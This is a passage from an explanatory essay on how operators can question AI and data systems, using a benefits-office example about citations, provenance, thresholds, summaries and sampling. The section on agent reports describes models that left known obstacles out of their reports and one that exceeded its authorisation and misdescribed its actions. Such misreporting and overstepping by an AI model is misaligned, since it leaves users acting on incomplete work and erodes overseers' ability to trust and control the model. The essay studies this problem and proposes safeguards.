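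nAnalyst, an assistant for people who monitor computer networks, shows what an interface can offer. As ntop's *Explainability* documentation describes, a panel beside each answer lists the steps the assistant took, with failed ones in red. The user can open a step to see the full SQL, the assistant's stated reason for it and the raw result. A "Run query" button sends the same SQL to the database again without involving the language model, so the user can confirm a number or see whether the data has changed since. ntop also asserts that nAnalyst does not hallucinate network data, but the page gives no test results.

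Rerunning a wrong query gives the same wrong count, so someone has to check what the query does, which is hard for an officer who can't read SQL. *SQLucid* (2024) notes that, without extra help, such users can only judge whether the result looks reasonable. Its interface explains each step of the query in plain language and shows the intermediate result. In the example, the officer might see that the claimant received 12 payments and that the second step kept only those *dated* during the job, which would expose the mistake.

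Some questions can't be answered from the database. *Query Carefully* (2025) presents a cancer database interface that tries to detect such questions, and warns that medical users without SQL skills may misinterpret results. In the benefits office, whether a claimant *intended* to hide earnings would be such a question, and a system that replied with the number of late declarations would be answering a different one.

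Nobody has good evidence on how well these displays work. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) studied people who could read SQL, but its data could not show whether they noticed when the model wrote a wrong query that gave no obvious sign of error. It proposes a future experiment with such errors planted, and a separate study of people who cannot read the query. Published accuracy scores don't help much either. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) audited two widely used tests, BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider 2.0-Snow, and found errors throughout their questions and reference answers.

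### How often citations support the claims

When the evidence is in documents, a system can use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model to write an answer with citations. These citations resemble where-provenance, but in most systems the model itself places them, so they can be wrong.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. For example, a genuine letter may confirm a claimant's earnings but be too old to justify a decision about March.

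Software can largely determine whether a web source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and agents. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed, since an internet archive had no record of them. Agents that write long research reports invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simple search. With a tool for checking links, three models reduced the share of addresses that did not open to below 1%.

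A working link to a paper is weak evidence that the paper supports the claim it is cited for. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), almost all the biomedical papers that the models cited existed, but one AI judge found that 15.9% did not support the claim, and another found 10.6%. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in a paper.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) found that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Even a long response counts as not fully supported if one statement in it is unsupported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

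Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, examined the AI Overviews that Google displayed above its search results for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Overviews lacked citations more often when the question was riskier (17.6% for high-risk questions, against 6.4% for low-risk ones). How well the cited pages supported the statements was unrelated to the answers' accuracy, as measured by physicians' criteria, so a user can't treat good citations as a sign of a good answer.

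Showing the cited passage saves the operator from searching a whole document, but the passage may support only part of the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and an AI judge decided whether it supported the whole claim. The researchers then looked for better quotations in the sections each model had read. The table shows results for six of the models.

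| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Almost all of Claude Opus 5's quotations supported at least part of the claim, and the guidelines usually contained evidence for the rest. A clinician would still have to find that evidence if, for example, a quotation confirmed a dose but not the age group it applies to.

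These percentages are not directly comparable. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) shows that the measured rate of unsupported citations depends on which software checks them and how much text it reads. The measured rate was several times higher when the software read only the beginning of a passage. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately set a strict standard by showing their judge only the quotation. Still, across these methods, a substantial share of citations fail to establish the whole claim.

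### Citations the model did not use

A citation can support a statement that the model got from somewhere else. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization, in which the model writes from what it learned in training and then attaches a source that fits. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the cited source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control that the earlier method lacked and found a much lower rate, roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Training search agents by rewarding correct answers did not reduce the rate.

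As with other doubtful explanations, the officer can often check the evidence itself. But if a source turns out to be wrong, it matters whether the model used it. The office can use the polynomial *a*·*b* + *c* to work out what follows if *b* is false, but a model that cited a discredited letter might make the same statement without it.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation next to a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases, across real chatbot conversations and controlled reruns. On three of the platforms, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages the system retrieved but did not cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page and may have come from the model's training. For ChatGPT, these unsupported claims averaged 2.84 on the study's factuality scale, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent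 citation supported. A single answer can therefore mix retrieved data with training data, so an interface should mark statements that have no retrieved source.

Errors can also enter when agents pass information to each other. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's output with the material it had received, across three research systems. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that combined all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62% of sampled sentences. But 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose in the agent that assembled them, and most of those were citation mistakes rather than invented content. The researchers told that agent to avoid uncited information and, in a separate change, replaced other agents' notes with original excerpts.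 These changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about 5%. An officer reading such a report should be able to open the original document as well as another agent's summary of it.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

When a model's statement has no retrieved source, an operator may ask where the model learned it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the complete training data of OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest model's training data has 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

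OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. Scanning all the data would take too long, so the developers sorted every starting point in it in advance, alphabetically by the text that follows. The tool can then look up a passage the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It keeps the stretches with the least common words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by their similarity to the whole conversation. For answers of about 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds on average.

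In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase and displayed documents containing it, most with a link to the original web page. The user could then judge whether the page was reliable.

A match does not show that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting it as a cause or as supporting evidence. If thousands of pages give the date of the Space Needle, removing the one on the screen from the training data would probably not change the answer. The model might also have learned the fact from a page with different wording, which the tool would not find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) demonstrates this weakness with computer code. Renaming a program's variables interrupts the match at each new name, and for longer passages OLMoTrace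 no longer ranks the true source first.

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less during training. Koh and Liang brought the method into modern machine learning in 2017. For a training example *z* and an output *x*, the estimate is:

−*g*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *g*(*z*) describes how the model's error on the training example *z* changes as each parameter changes, and *g*(*x*) does the same for the output *x*. *H* describes how the error over the whole training set curves as the parameters change together, and so how much changing them would increase the error on the other examples. A negative result means that giving *z* more weight would make the model more likely to produce *x*.

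For a model with 32 billion parameters, *H* would have 32 billion rows and as many columns. Approximations make it unnecessary to write out the full matrix, but Liu and colleagues still consider the method intractable for trillions of tokens. The method also only estimates the effect of a small change in the document's weight. Retraining the model without the document and comparing the answers would test the document's effect directly, but would take far too much computation for a single query.

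Both methods need access to the training data, which the developers of most commercial models do not release. Neither would show the benefits officer whether the model's training data included enough people paid every four weeks; the developers have to count them to find out.

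## Questioning how results are selected and displayed

The system has picked 8,000 payments out of 10 million, put them in order and reduced each one to a few lines on a screen. Presentation queries are about these choices, which can give an officer a false picture of the week's overpayments even after the officer has confirmed that a flag was justified and that every record behind it is correct.

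### Moving the threshold

Suppose the records contain 12,000 true overpayments this week, and 4,000 of them are among the 8,000 flagged cases. An officer who investigates 40 flags will find about 20 overpayments, and after a few weeks will know that roughly half the flags are right. This share is the system's precision. The system's recall, the share of all overpayments that it flagged, is only one third. The officer can't work this out from the list, because the list leaves out the 8,000 overpayments the system missed and would look the same if it had missed none or 80,000.

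The selection depends on the threshold of 0.40. If the interface lets officers move the threshold, they can see how the list would change. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Threshold | Flags a week | Flags per officer | True overpayments among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3,000 | 15 | 2,100 | 70% | 17.5% |
| 0.40 (current) | 8,000 | 40 | 4,000 | 50% | 33% |
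| 0.30 | 16,000 | 80 | 6,000 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 40,000 | 200 | 9,000 | 22.5% | 75% |

The system has already scored every payment, so it can immediately count the flags at any threshold. It can't count the true overpayments below 0.40, because nobody has investigated those cases. An interface with only a slider and a count would therefore show the officers how much more work a lower threshold would create, but not how many more overpayments they would find.

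They have to open cases below the threshold to learn that. In this example, 8,000 payments score between 0.30 and 0.40, and 2,000 of them are overpayments, so an officer who investigated 40 payments in that range would find about ten overpayments. Forty random unflagged payments would probably include none, since only about one in 1,250 is an overpayment. But the office would have to sample the whole range to discover the 3,000 overpayments that score under 0.20.

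The threshold may also reflect how many staff the office has, since 0.40 produces as many flags as its officers can check in a week. With twice as many officers, the office could have set it at 0.30. The interface should label a payment that scored 0.39 differently from one that an officer investigated and found correct, because no officer has checked the first. It also has to keep a trial threshold separate from the live one, so that an officer can try other thresholds without changing which cases colleagues receive.

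### Rankings, averages and maps

The order of a list matters most when the operator can't finish it. Suppose an officer has time to check one more payment, and the list still includes one of £60 that scores 0.90 and one of £2,000 that scores 0.45. Sorting by score puts the £60 payment first. If the scores are treated as probabilities, the expected overpayments are £54 and £900, so sorting by expected value puts the £2,000 payment first. Either order can be reasonable, but the officer needs to know which one is on the screen and be able to change it. A ranking also hides the size of the gap between neighbouring cases, which may be a thousandth of a point or half the scale.

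An average can hide the fact that decides a case. Suppose claimants lose part of their benefit in any month when they earn more than £1,000, and the screen shows that a claimant earned an average of £800 a month last year. The average is accurate, but the claimant earned £1,600 in each of six months and nothing in the other six, so they went over the limit six times. If the officer can click on the average to open the 12 monthly figures, they can easily see which months were over the limit.

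Operators may need to ask similar questions about maps. A manager might see a map with 300 flags in one district and 60 in another. If the first district had 100,000 payments and the second 5,000, the flag rate is four times as high in the second (1.2% against 0.3%), but a map coloured by the number of flags would make the first look worse. A third district may be blank because it had no suspicious payments or because its employers' reports haven't arrived. The manager could find out which by turning on a layer that shows where reports are missing, if the developers built one and the manager knows it is there.

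### What a summary leaves out

When a system summarises a claimant's file, the officer needs a list of what the summary leaves out and why. If the summary omits a letter in which the claimant reported extra earnings in February, the right next step depends on why it was left out.

| Why the letter is not in the summary | What the officer can do |
|---|---|
| The system did not search the archive of scanned post | Search the archive separately |
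| The system found the scan but could not read it | Open the scan |
| The officer's account has no permission to see it | Ask a colleague who has access |
| The letter ranked 21st and the system used only 20 documents | Raise the limit and run the summary again |
| The system used the letter but cut it from the summary for length | Open the letter or ask for a longer summary |

A system can list only the exclusions it has a record of. For example, it can name 40 documents that ranked too low, but if it never searched an archive, it can't list the archive's contents. At most, it can name the databases it searched and the ones it did not.

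The art historians whom Sipos and colleagues observed asked about the source, scope and amount of the output from imgs.ai, their image search tool. For example, they asked which museum a painting came from, whether the tool recommended works only from certain periods, and how many images from a particular museum it could recommend.

The XAI Question Bank had a question about sample size, but only for training data. It also had a question about the kind of output, which Sipos and colleagues took to mean the type, such as images or text. Neither question helps a historian judge whether a museum has no paintings of a certain subject when the tool shows none. The tool may hold only a few of the museum's records, or it may reach a fixed limit on the number of images before showing the relevant paintings.

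The historians could also change how imgs.ai measured the similarity between images, and therefore which images came first. This led to two more new questions: how a setting affects the system, and what the result would be if the user changed it. The existing questions dealt only with settings that developers choose. An officer who moves the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 is asking the same kind of question. Sipos and colleagues kept only new questions that they thought were relevant to other AI systems.

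### From overview to detail

An interface that offered all these functions at once would be unusable, so designers need an order for presenting them. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed one in 1996 for exploring large data collections on a screen: overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand.

In the benefits office, the overview could be a chart of how many payments received each score, with a line at the threshold. The officer zooms in on scores between 0.30 and 0.40, filters for payments of more than £1,000, and opens one of the remaining cases. The officer can then ask about the reasons for the score and the records behind it.

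The usual list of flagged payments reverses much of this order. The system filters the payments before the officer sees them, and the officer starts with the details of the first case. An officer who has never seen the overview has little reason to wonder about payments just below the cutoff for flagging.

The overview also needs careful design. If most of the 10 million payments have scores near zero and the tallest bar on the chart is 500 pixels high, a bar for all 8,000 flags would be less than half a pixel high, and the officer would see an empty space. A logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the number by ten, would make the flags visible but make it harder to see how rare they are. Filters can also mislead later. If an officer hides payments under £1,000 on Monday and the setting is still active on Tuesday, the officer, rather than the system, has caused the omission.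 A history of the user's actions, which is on Shneiderman's fuller list of tasks, would help, as would a permanent line at the top of the screen showing how many cases the current filters hide.

Showing details on demand also limits how much explanation the officer has to read. With 40 cases a week, reading a full account of each score, its inputs and its alternatives would take up the time meant for investigating. But the officer will only ask for a detail if something on the first screen suggests it matters. That screen should therefore show that an employer's report is missing, even if the reasons are one click away.

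### When the system gives a single recommendation

A flag turns a score into yes or no, so payments that scored 0.41 and 0.95 look the same unless the interface displays the scores. The scores also need some explanation, because an officer may read 0.70 as a 70% chance of an overpayment. That is right only if about 70% of payments with that score turn out to be overpayments, which the office can check against past investigations.

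The score itself may also be unstable. Developers can train the model several times on different samples of past cases and compare the scores for one payment. If they range from 0.66 to 0.73, the flag does not depend on the sample. If they range from 0.25 to 0.60, a different sample might have removed the flag, and the interface should show this range. The flag may still be wrong when the range is narrow, because every version of the model may be using the same wrong earnings figure.

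Some systems go further and recommend what to do. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, examines military systems of this kind, which support decisions about whom or what to attack. It draws on published research and interviews with experts. Armies want these tools largely because they are fast. In one experiment he cites, a planning tool cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes.

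Holland Michel argues that reaching a decision to use force used to take many separate steps, with people involved in each. A complex system can carry out several of the analyses itself and combine them into one output. The user then has no intermediate results to check or correct, and can only approve or refuse the plan as a whole. In practice, the user is deciding whether to rely on the system. That decision gets harder as the system takes over more steps, because each step adds uncertainties and assumptions that the user would have to consider. An error in an early step can also carry through to all the later ones.

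In its comments on the report, the ICRC gives an example of how such an output might look. The system states with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The statement contains at least three judgements (that the vehicle is a tank, that it belongs to the enemy and that it is a threat), and the user cannot tell which judgement the 85% refers to. If it applied to each of the three separately, and they were independent, the chance that all three were right would be only about 61%. The recommendation to use artillery has no confidence figure, and it depends on other matters, such as who else is nearby.

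The same thing could happen in the benefits office. Suppose the system matches a claimant to an employer's report, calculates the overpayment, decides that the claimant should repay it and drafts a letter. The officer sees "Recover £310", with buttons to approve or reject it. The officer believes that the claimant was overpaid, but by £120, because the system has ignored an allowance for childcare. Approving would demand too much money, and rejecting would leave a real overpayment unrecovered. An interface that kept the steps separate would let the officer correct the allowance and have the system redo only the calculation and the letter.

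There is a good case for combining the steps. International humanitarian law requires commanders to assess information from all available sources, and there may be far more of it than their staff can read in time. The ICRC accepts that a well-designed system could help them do this and reduce the risk to civilians. It disagrees with the more enthusiastic view about whether users can still examine what the system gives them. It recommends that users be able to understand and challenge the output, check it against another source of information, and have enough time to think. It adds that designers should consider the type, quality and quantity of information that helps people understand a situation, which is different from displaying everything available.

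Showing the steps would answer only part of Holland Michel's argument. As a system becomes more complex, its assumptions become harder to show users in any form, so even users who are willing to examine them may be unable to judge them. Checking also takes time. If the tool's main attraction is that it turns hours into minutes, an officer who opens every step loses much of the time saved and may be under pressure not to check. The ICRC points out that slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

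The argument is a forecast based on how the technology was developing. Holland Michel conducted interviews in 2021, when modern machine learning was not yet widely used in critical roles in decisions to use force, and the report does not measure how often users approved bad plans. The argument about the interface is still persuasive, because a screen with only two buttons prevents even a careful user from making a partial correction.

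### The agent's report as a display

When an agent finishes a task, the user often reads only its final report. This report is a display of the agent's work and, like a list or a map, can mislead by leaving something out.

Suppose an officer asks an agent to check an employer's 12 monthly reports for a claimant's undeclared earnings. The September report is missing. The agent checks the other 11 correctly and reports, "The employer's reports show no undeclared earnings." This is true of the 11 reports it read, but the officer will probably assume it covers the whole year and close the case.

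Recent models do leave out such obstacles. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, acknowledges that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the accompanying system card, a document on the models' safety tests, which describes both models as similar to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". "Known" means that the models had come across the obstacle and still left it out. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI is investigating the causes.

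OpenAI had already abandoned one release, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over this kind of problem, and confirmed the decision in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, in The Business Times, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short both in staying within its authorisation and in how it described its work to the user. In internal tests, the model had not always accurately disclosed which actions it had taken.

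A broken tool creates a similar risk to a missing file, because an answer written without a working search can look just like one based on a search that found nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with a broken search tool in its section on deceptive interactions with users. The officer would close the case whether or not the model intended to deceive.

These results do not show how often omissions occur in office work, but they suggest that upgrading to a newer, more capable model will not necessarily make reports more complete. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced omissions. A benefits office could similarly tell its agent to begin every report by listing anything it failed to find or open.

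But instructions still rely on the model to report its own failures. The software that logs the agent's actions can show them independently, in a line above the report such as "12 files requested, 11 opened, 1 not found: September." The officer then doesn't have to search a log of several hundred actions for the one that failed. The nAnalyst panel does something similar for network data by marking failed steps in red.

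A search can miss a document without the log showing a failure. If the September report exists only as a scan and the agent's search covers only typed text, the search will run normally and return no results. The log will record it as successful, and the line above the report will show no problem. To notice the gap, the officer has to be able to ask which kinds of document the search covers and how many documents in this claimant's file it could not have found.

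## Why very large datasets make questioning harder

As a dataset grows, people can check a smaller share of it, and a computer takes longer to answer questions about it. A larger dataset also offers more ways to find a pattern that arose by chance. Designers can ease each of these problems, but they usually have to give up some accuracy or decide in advance which questions operators will ask.

### Finding rare errors

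Suppose 10,000 of the benefits office's 10 million payment records (0.1%) contain a wrong earnings figure. A manager who suspects a problem asks an officer to check 100 records picked at random.

Let *p* be the share of records that are wrong. A random record is right with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* random records are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong record is therefore:

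1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, the chance of finding an error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the officer will probably find nothing wrong. For a 95% chance, 0.999ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995.

| Records checked at random | Chance of at least one wrong record |
|---|---|
| 40 (one officer's weekly caseload) | 3.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
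| 2,995 | 95% |

Because the formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, a sample of 2,995 works about as well for 100 million records as for 10 million if the error rate is the same. But at an error rate of 0.1%, 100 million records contain 100,000 errors, and the sample would include only about three of them. A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the dataset has none. If 5,000 of the 10 million records were wrong, a sample of 2,995 would miss all of them 22% of the time.

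The formula also assumes that the officer recognises every wrong figure. An officer who notices only half of them needs a sample of about 6,000 records. At five minutes a record, even 2,995 records take about 250 hours to check.

Targeted sampling works better than random sampling when the officer has a good idea of where the errors are. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 wrong records are among 200,000 from employers that recently changed their payroll software. In that group 4% of records are wrong, so checking 74 random records from it gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the officer picks a group with a lower error rate than average, targeting works worse than random sampling. Even with a good guess, the officer can't use a targeted sample to estimate the overall error rate or find unexpected kinds of error, so the office needs a random sample as well.

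*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in a project to build a statewide database of police use of force from more than 1.5 million pages of records. Journalists use a language model to extract details such as the names of officers who used force, and often read whole documents to check its answers. An engineer's search for keywords such as "Officer" and "Captain" cut the review time by a factor of seven, but it missed relevant passages and returned many irrelevant ones.

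The flagged payments can't replace a random sample, because an earnings figure that is too low can hide an overpayment and keep the case from reaching an officer.

### The cost of computing an answer

Some explanations take so much computation that a system can't produce them exactly while the operator waits. The Shapley method needs a score for every combination of known features, and each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so 20 features have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If the software fills in the unknown features from 100 other cases and each score takes a thousandth of a second, one exact explanation takes about 29 hours. (Shortcuts exist for some models, such as those built from decision trees.)

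Approximation makes this manageable. The software can start from another case, swap in the claimant's values one at a time in a random order, and record how much each swap changes the score. This requires computing 21 scores. Repeating it for 1,000 random orders and averaging the changes takes 21 seconds. Halving the random error in the result requires four times as many orders. If two features have similar attributions, a second run may reverse their ranking, so the interface should show a margin of error beside each number.

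Even 21 seconds is a long wait for an officer in the middle of a case. The office could compute explanations overnight for all 8,000 flags, which would take 50 computers about an hour. Explaining all 10 million payments would take the same computers seven weeks, so an officer who asks about an unflagged payment would still have to wait. What-if queries are harder to prepare for because the operator chooses the new value. Stored explanations also go out of date when someone corrects a record or the developers change the model.

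Questions about totals can have answers that are too long to use. If a manager asks which records are behind the year's average payment, the complete answer is a list of all 10 million. Summarised provenance puts the records into groups instead. It might show that 9.7 million earnings figures came from employers and 250,000 from claimants, and that the software filled in the other 50,000 with an average. The manager can then open the group of filled-in figures. But someone has to choose the groups, and a fault that affects people paid every four weeks will be hard to notice if the summary doesn't show them separately.

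A language model that answers questions about provenance needs a summary too, because it can read only a limited amount of text at once. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions about large scientific computing jobs while they run. The system maintains a compact description of how data moves between tasks and which parameters and outputs it captures. The model works from this description instead of the raw provenance records. The description can help the model find the right field to search, but it can't show that one value in the field is wrong.

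When a language model answers a question about a long document, the user has no database query to trace. Lin and colleagues' software, BLIP, works backwards from the answer. It looks for a small set of sentences that leads the same model to the same answer, where removing any one of them would change that answer. Testing every subset of *n* sentences would take 2ⁿ tests. Removing sentences one at a time takes far fewer, but for papers averaging 9,000 tokens it still took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question.

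BLIP first divides the document into about 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It can then add blocks from the top of the list until the model gives the original answer, or repeatedly halve the range it has to search. Finally, it removes unnecessary sentences from what is left, sometimes in batches that double in size. The whole process costs about as much as asking the original question. Asking the model to name its own sources is simpler but much less reliable. In tests of three models that are now old, the sentences they named reproduced the answer in only 53% to 74% of cases.

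The sentences BLIP finds are enough for the model to produce its answer, but a person might not reach the same answer from them. If the answer is wrong, BLIP will find text that reproduces the wrong answer, which may help the reader spot the mistake. The method suits questions such as who used force, but not averages. Lin and colleagues point out that the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the number 3 alone would count as a minimal source. Similarly, an officer checking someone's average earnings over a year could be given one monthly payslip, which wouldn't show the earnings for the other 11 months.

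### What half a second does

*The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis* (Liu and Heer, 2014) tested how delay affects people exploring data. Sixteen people with data analysis experience explored two datasets for up to 30 minutes each. One contained 4.5 million check-ins from a location-sharing service, and the other contained 140 million US flight records. For one dataset, the researchers added a half-second delay to the main operations without telling the participants. They had first tried a full second, but pilot participants found the system unusable.

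The delay mattered most for brushing, in which the user moves the pointer over a bar in one chart and the matching data lights up in the others. The response time for brushing rose from 20 milliseconds to 520. Participants brushed less, loaded fewer distinct portions of the data, and made fewer observations, generalisations and hypotheses per minute. They didn't give up sooner, and the delay had no significant effect on how often they voiced questions.

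Zooming already took a second, and the extra delay did not significantly change how often people tried to zoom. A one-second response may therefore be acceptable for opening a new view but too slow for running the pointer along a chart. People who had the slow version first still made observations at a lower rate in the second session, after the delay had gone.

Six of the 16 participants reported no difference in speed, and 15 thought the delay had not influenced them. An office therefore can't count on its officers to say that a slow interface is limiting their checks. However, the researchers did not score the observations for correctness, and the participants were exploring freely rather than deciding whether to accept a particular result. The experiment shows that delay reduces how much people examine, but it did not measure how many errors they miss.

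Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2025) list several methods that designers can combine to reduce delay. A data cube stores totals in advance for every combination of values in a few fields. With 12 months, 50 districts and 40 industries, it would hold 24,000 totals in place of 10 million records, but it can't answer a question about age if the designer left age out. Prefetching loads data that the user will probably want next, which helps only if the system predicts correctly. A system can also calculate a quick answer from a sample.

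### Approximate answers that the user checks later

A quick answer from a sample may be wrong, and waiting for the exact one interrupts the work. *Trust, but Verify* (Moritz, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) describes Pangloss, a tool designed to avoid this choice. It displays an approximate chart within about a tenth of a second. If users want to rely on the chart, they click "Remember", and an ordinary database computes the exact result in the background while they carry on. When the exact result is ready, the chart's entry in a list turns from orange to blue. Orange lines over the exact chart show the earlier estimates, and stripes mark any groups that the sample missed.

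Five data analysts at Microsoft used Pangloss to explore 170 million flight records. Exact queries took about a minute. The estimates in bar charts generally had an uncertainty of 1% to 2%, but this rose sharply for averages and narrow filters. At first, most of the analysts had to be reminded to save their findings. By the end, four saved them regularly, while one refused to save any. The analysts mostly requested exact results for charts with high uncertainty and trusted the others.

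One analyst said the exact results had not fundamentally changed their conclusions. Three other data scientists then used Pangloss on their own data, which in one case had 994 million rows. One of them found an unexplained drop on a single day and decided to raise it with their team. These studies show that analysts will work with estimates and come back to check them. However, Moritz and colleagues did not plant errors or compare Pangloss with a tool that lacked the check, so the studies don't establish how often it catches a mistake.

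Operators should look mainly at uncertain charts only if the stated uncertainty is accurate. Moritz and colleagues cite an analysis of 70,000 approximate queries at Facebook in which many of the error estimates were too wide or too narrow.

Samples also represent rare items poorly. In a chart of flights out of Washington state, the sample missed an airline with 169 flights. If the benefits office used a random 1% of its payments, a manager could get a good estimate of average earnings in each district, but a claimant with 12 payments would have an 89% chance of not appearing in the sample. An officer about to ask that claimant for money needs the exact records, and an air traffic controller with seconds to act can't come back later for the exact answer.

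### Patterns that appear by chance

A manager who can explore the data quickly will eventually see something striking. Suppose the manager divides the week's payments by 50 districts, 12 industries and four types of claim, which makes 2,400 groups of equal size. The 8,000 flags average 3.3 per group. If the flags fell entirely at random, about 50 groups would still have eight or more, which is more than twice the average. The manager could easily mistake one of these groups for a fraud ring.

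The formula for sampling errors also describes this multiple comparisons problem. If each comparison has a 5% chance of producing a false pattern, the chance that 20 independent comparisons produce at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. More records make a single comparison more reliable, but people often use the extra records to divide the data more finely, which adds comparisons.

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people fall for such patterns. They gave 28 students invented data about shoppers or sleep, in which only some of the variables were related. The students had up to 15 minutes to explore the data with charts and write down any observations they thought were reliable. Over 60% of these observations were false, and nearly all the mistakes were claims about patterns that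 did not exist.

The datasets had only 300 or 1,000 records, so the result comes from looking at many charts rather than from the size of the data. A large dataset with many fields encourages people to look at many charts. Besides the five or six findings each student reported, the researchers identified an average of 22 comparisons that the student had made but not written down.

Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Odds and Insights* that the 60% figure is hard to interpret. The students saw no measure of uncertainty and weren't told how much worse a false finding was than a missed one, so they may have tried to find as much as possible. In the researchers' own experiment, 180 people looked at 12, 16 or 20 charts at once and decided which sales regions were profitable, based on 20 stores in each. They gained or lost points under a scheme that made it worthwhile to keep false findings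 to 25%.

When the charts showed confidence intervals, 39% of the regions that participants identified as profitable were false findings. When the charts showed curves for the likely range of the average, 34% were. People who saw only dots for individual stores did worse than a statistical test that didn't adjust for the number of charts. Displaying uncertainty helped, but participants still missed the target. They also didn't become noticeably stricter when they had more charts to judge, and only two of the 180 described adjusting in advance for the number of comparisons.

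The most reliable remedy is to test a pattern on data that wasn't used to find it. When Zgraggen and colleagues tested the students' findings on the same data, about 11% of those that passed were false, compared with about 5% when they used new data. The benefits office gets new payments every week, so the manager can wait to see whether the suspicious group stands out again. If no new data will arrive, an analyst can set aside part of the dataset at the start, but then each test has fewer records and may miss a real pattern.

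Correcting statistically for every comparison the person made, including those they ignored, worked almost as well as using fresh data. But the researchers had to reconstruct these comparisons from eye-tracking and video, which would be impractical in most offices. A stricter test also rejects more real patterns, so how strict it should be depends on whether a false accusation or a missed fraud would do more harm.

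### When an agent does the exploring

Software can make far more comparisons than a student using a mouse. Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues warned in *Towards Sustainable Insights* that tools which automatically suggest charts and correlations greatly increase the risk of false discoveries. In their example, from an online survey, people who had been in a sauna were more likely to know that the database researcher Mike Stonebraker is not a character in *The Simpsons*.

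An AI agent can now spend hours comparing groups in a large dataset and report only the results it selects as interesting. Someone who reads "Flags are unusually common among cleaners in the northern district" can't judge the finding without knowing whether the agent checked three groups or 2,400. The interface should show how many groups the agent checked, along with the comparisons that found nothing unusual.

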